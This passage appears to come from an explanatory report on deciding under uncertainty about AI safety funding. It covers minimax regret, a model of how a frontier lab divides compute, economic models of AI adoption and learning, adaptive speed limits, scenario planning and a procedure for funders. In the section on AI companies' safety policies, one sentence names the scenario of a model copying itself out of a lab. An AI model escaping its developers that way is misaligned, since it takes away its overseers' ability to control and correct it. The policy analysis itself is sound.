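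Minimax regret avoids that problem because it compares options within each situation. But it would favour the project even if good evidence made a large spillover 95 percent likely. Its ranking of two options can also change when a third is added. Suppose the foundation could instead campaign against this kind of research, which would remove 3 points of risk if spillover is large and add 5 if it is small. The largest regret is now 4 points for funding, 3 for refusing and 7 for the campaign. The rule now favours refusing, although the only change is an added option that the foundation doesn't want.

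When a compromise is available, minimax regret often favours it. If the project's effects grow in proportion to its budget, funding two thirds of it limits the largest regret to two thirds of a point.

### Who gives up compute for safety research

Gan uses minimax regret in a paper on how a frontier lab should divide its compute. The setting is again the 18-month scenario, where safety research starts with 5 percent of compute, customers get 45 percent, and capability research gets 50 percent. Any more compute for safety has to come from the other two.

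If the compute comes from customers, they lose services but every advance in capability arrives on schedule. If it comes from capability research, AI develops more slowly. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each advance, so the same transfer of compute removes 25 percent more cumulative hazard than if it came from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free once the lab finishes its capability research.

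Which source of compute harms customers less therefore depends on how much of the freed compute they can use. In Gan's main case, a regulator allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If customers can use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the research ends, taking compute from them does less harm than taking it from capability research. Below that threshold, capability research is the better source because delay harms customers less.

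If the lab can pass all the freed compute to customers, their share rises to 95 percent, well above the threshold. They should then give up some of that compute for extra safety work, which raises safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers that probability to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Early models are less useful and run on less compute, so customers lose little when the lab serves them less then, and the knowledge gained protects every later model.

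If the freed compute is unsuitable for serving customers, the share for customers stays at 45 percent and capability research should give up some compute too. The best fixed split then cuts capability research to 41 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 55 percent.

The threshold depends on several assumptions. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, taking compute from it loses less value than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 percent. If safety research is much less productive than assumed, it is better to take compute from customers, because researchers would learn too little from slowing down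 to justify the delay.

The result depends most on how Gan values customer services. The main case assumes that their value grows with the square root of the amount supplied. If the exponent is one quarter instead of one half, extra services lose value faster, the threshold rises above 100 percent, and resources for safety should always come from capability research. If the exponent is three quarters, the threshold falls to 43 percent and the resources should come from customer services in both cases.

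### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

Gan then supposes that the regulator must fix the split before learning how safety research works. The paper considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive, or its results apply only partly to stronger models. In others, the danger continues after the 18 months, or safety work also advances capability.

For each possible split, Gan calculates the risk under each of the 13 possibilities and subtracts the lowest risk the regulator could have achieved by knowing in advance which one was true. Among the splits that meet the limits on lost services and delay in every case, Gan chooses the one whose largest difference is smallest. If customers can use all the freed compute, that split is 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety and 35.5 percent for customers.

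| How safety research turns out | Risk with the chosen split | Regret in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| A quarter as productive | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| Results apply only partly to stronger models | 77.1% | 0.0 |
| Danger continues at full strength afterwards | 99.3% | 0.0 |
| Safety work also advances capability | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| It advances capability and improves with more compute | 36.2% | 5.9 |

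In the ten cases without spillover, committing early loses at most 0.28 points across all the budgets Gan tries. The productivity of safety research changes how much risk remains but hardly changes which split within the budget is best. Because a split's cost to customers doesn't depend on productivity, the regulator also knows in advance which splits are within the budget.

In Gan's spillover cases, each unit of safety compute also advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. Better models then arrive sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who had known this could have justified more safety research. The regret of 5.4 points therefore comes from doing too little of it. Even with spillover, the chosen split lowers the risk from 75 to 58.7 percent. This result does not support the worry that spillover makes safety research harmful, but Gan assumes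 a spillover too weak to test that worry properly.

Finding out whether safety work advances capability would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. This gives a funder a reason to measure capability spillover first, although both results apply only to these 13 cases and to splits that stay fixed throughout.

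Regret can also be low when disaster is nearly certain. If the danger continues afterwards, the risk is 99.3 percent but the regret is zero, because no affordable split does better. Gan adds that measuring regret in probabilities makes differences look small when risk is very high, so a regulator who measured it in cumulative hazard might choose a different split.

### Whether learning favours going slowly

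A fixed split does not change as people learn more. Economists who allow for this learning disagree about whether it favours slow or fast adoption of AI.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. In the paper's example, people start out believing there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will come. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers that probability, to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40.

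In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the industries where it could do least harm. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Adoption is slower in the second case because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay matters less when the future benefits are so large.

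This result assumes that how quickly people learn doesn't depend on how much they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only through use. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

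Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, the harm would be 3 if it exists, and the next period counts 90 percent as much as this one. Without learning, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 33 percent. If people can learn from use and then withdraw the technology, it is worthwhile up to about 49 percent, because they would go through only one bad period before finding out.

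If they can't withdraw it, learning makes optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder. At a 25 percent chance of harm, the best first-period adoption falls from 100 to 78 percent. At 35 percent, it rises from zero to 46 percent. (Two formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebra errors, so these figures come from the payoffs behind them.)

The next table gives Gans's general results on how learning changes early adoption. Here, "optimists" are people who would adopt AI even if they could learn nothing more about it.

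| How people learn about harm | They can withdraw AI | They cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | faster | slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
| By waiting or testing in a lab | no change | slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The disagreement is therefore mostly about where evidence comes from, which probably differs from one harm to another. A laboratory study can't show how a chatbot will change schools over ten years, but testers can check before a model is released whether it helps people make pathogens. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something, and they suggest trying the technology in a few industries.

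Neither model covers the kind of catastrophe at issue in this debate. Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and then respond to. If the harm is an irreversible loss of control, people who discover it through use may no longer be able to respond. Learning from use is still valuable for spotting milder warning signs, if they come before the disaster.

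### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People can learn about AI both by using it and by waiting, and an AI company usually learns more than its regulator. The company may also be too eager, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works well whatever the company knows.

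One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator uses only public information to decide how far it would let the technology advance. The company may go more slowly but is forbidden to go further. For example, the regulator might allow a company to double the scale of its system this year, and to double it again next year only if tests find no serious problem.

An overeager company will go as far as the limit allows, so the regulator gets the path it would have chosen anyway. The company may stop earlier if it privately discovers a danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that whenever such a company chooses to go slower, society does at least as well as on the regulator's own path. No other kind of rule gives a better worst-case guarantee. They also show that the limit is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to abandon. This matters for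 AI because companies may otherwise expect a government to give in.

The regulator's path still depends on its estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous. The guarantee protects only against ignorance of what the company knows and wants, so two regulators with different views of AI risk would set different limits. The model also includes only one company, so it leaves out the fear that a rival under no limit will take the lead.

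In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that taxes alone fail when developers disagree about the danger and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. They recommend that the regulator first determine whether a system needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a related result with a fixed tax on risky research and a hard cap on experiments.

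### Plans that hold up across many scenarios

Robust decision-making starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and change it to remove the worst failures. They look for a plan that performs acceptably in most of those futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one.

The foundation can try a small version with its reliability project, which directly cuts risk by 0.2 points. The table shows the net reduction in risk for three amounts of acceleration and three of the earlier estimates of what a month of delay is worth. It leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner.

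| Acceleration | Month worth 0.08 points | Month worth 0.5 points | Month worth 2.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| One week | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.47 |
| Four weeks | 0.13 | −0.26 | −2.47 |

The project does good in six of the nine cases. An analyst using maximin or minimax regret would reject it because of the result in the bottom right corner. An analyst using robust decision-making would notice that all the failures involve at least a week of acceleration, and would look for ways the foundation could prevent that. For example, the researchers could share their method only with the labs' safety teams. If this limited acceleration to a day but reduced the direct benefit to 0.15 points, the project would still cut risk by 0.05 to 0.15 points in every column. The foundation would avoid a large loss in the severe cases by accepting a slightly smaller benefit in the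 mild ones.

Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* applies this way of thinking to AI companies' safety policies, which set out dangerous capabilities that would lead a company to add protections or hold back a model. Mengesha thinks these policies control one company's releases well but depend too much on prevention working. They lack plans for problems that spread across companies or types of danger, such as a model that copies itself out of a lab but fails to improve itself further.

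Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to such scenarios. AI labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

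This would let people who disagree about the probability of a disaster still agree on what to do if one begins. But companies have reasons to resist, since published triggers limit their freedom to bargain with regulators and a false alarm could be expensive. Mengesha also warns that a threshold set too low loses credibility, while one set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Analysts would still have to test plans across scenarios, but the registry would give them material to do it with.

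### Unequal costs of error

A simpler argument for acting under uncertainty is that one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument for preparing early. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the results could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have testing facilities and trained staff somewhat earlier than they needed them.

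Suppose unnecessary preparation wastes $1 billion and being unprepared costs $20 billion. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. The unequal costs lower the probability required to justify preparation, but the argument still depends on the probability being above that threshold.

Sarma and colleagues give the opposing case equal attention. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present problems. Premature regulation can favour large companies over small ones, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Taken to extremes, the argument for precaution would justify almost any measure, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe.

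Sarma and colleagues recommend prioritizing measures that are useful whenever powerful AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Measures that make sense only if powerful AI is near, such as strict safety rules now, need an explicit assumption about timing and a plan for revisiting it. If AI systems completed several-week software projects without help, that would be one sign that forecasts of a later arrival need revising. But they warn against tying automatic responses to such signs, because AI has already passed many striking milestones without much change in policy.

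The argument is weaker for safety work with capability spillover. Building a testing facility too early mostly wastes money, whereas a safety project that speeds up AI can add to the danger it was meant to reduce, and the estimated loss from funding it by mistake has to include that harm. In the opening example, missing a good project is twice as bad as funding a bad one, but the foundation should still refuse if a large spillover is more than two thirds likely.

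### A procedure for funders

These methods suggest a procedure that a foundation could use without settling on one rule:

1. List the project's main effects, including what it would displace and how developers might respond.
2. For each uncertain quantity, find the value at which the project's net effect would be zero.
3. Compare those break-even values with the plausible ranges, and identify the assumption that could change the sign.
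4. Look for a reversible step that would provide information about that assumption before the foundation commits itself.

For the reliability project, the list includes the direct benefit, the acceleration, and the chance that developers respond by moving faster. With a week of acceleration, the project breaks even when a month of delay is worth 0.87 points. That value is well inside the range of estimates in the table above, so the project could be net positive or net negative depending on how much a month of delay is worth.

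The foundation can't determine that value by itself, but it can learn more about acceleration, for instance by checking whether the new method improves general capability or makes models cheaper to train. It can also reduce acceleration by controlling what the researchers publish. Both are better uses of its time than refining the estimate of the direct benefit, unless it has reason to think the benefit is too small to outweigh the acceleration.

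In the opening example, the foundation could run a small pilot to learn whether spillover is large, then fund the full project only if spillover is small. If the pilot is perfectly accurate and harmless, this plan reduces risk by 2 points when spillover is small and by zero when it is large. No decision rule would then rank refusing outright above running the pilot.

A real pilot would be less reliable. Suppose it gives the wrong answer one time in five and adds 0.1 points of risk by spreading some of the method. It then lowers expected risk by 1.5 points if spillover is small and raises it by 0.3 points if spillover is large. For credences in large spillover from 0.5 to 0.8, the pilot lowers expected risk by between 0.06 and 0.6 points, so someone who could reach no verdict on the full project can now favour the pilot. Minimax regret also favours the pilot, with a largest regret of 0.5 points,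 and only maximin still rejects it.

This works only if a step can actually be reversed. The foundation can stop paying researchers, but competitors can keep using any technique that has been published. A pilot that trains a new model or releases code may already have caused most of the acceleration it was supposed to measure. Waiting for results also delays the safety work, which is harmful if that work is urgent.

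The procedure also can't count effects that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the central difficulty in assessing frontier AI, because analysts tend to look for disasters like past ones. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary bomb in Atlanta, given the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of radioactive caesium. The proposed method would lengthen a foundation's list of effects, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that it can't make the list complete.

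A funder who wants to approve a project can also set the plausible ranges to exclude the bad cases. This would be harder if the funder wrote the ranges down before calculating the result, or asked a critic of the project to suggest some of them.

A foundation can also approve many projects that each pass but together do harm. If 50 grants each brought powerful AI forward by a day and the effects added up, it would arrive more than seven weeks sooner. The later grants might also remove less risk because they work on the same faults as the earlier ones. The foundation therefore needs to run the calculation for its whole portfolio as well as for each grant.
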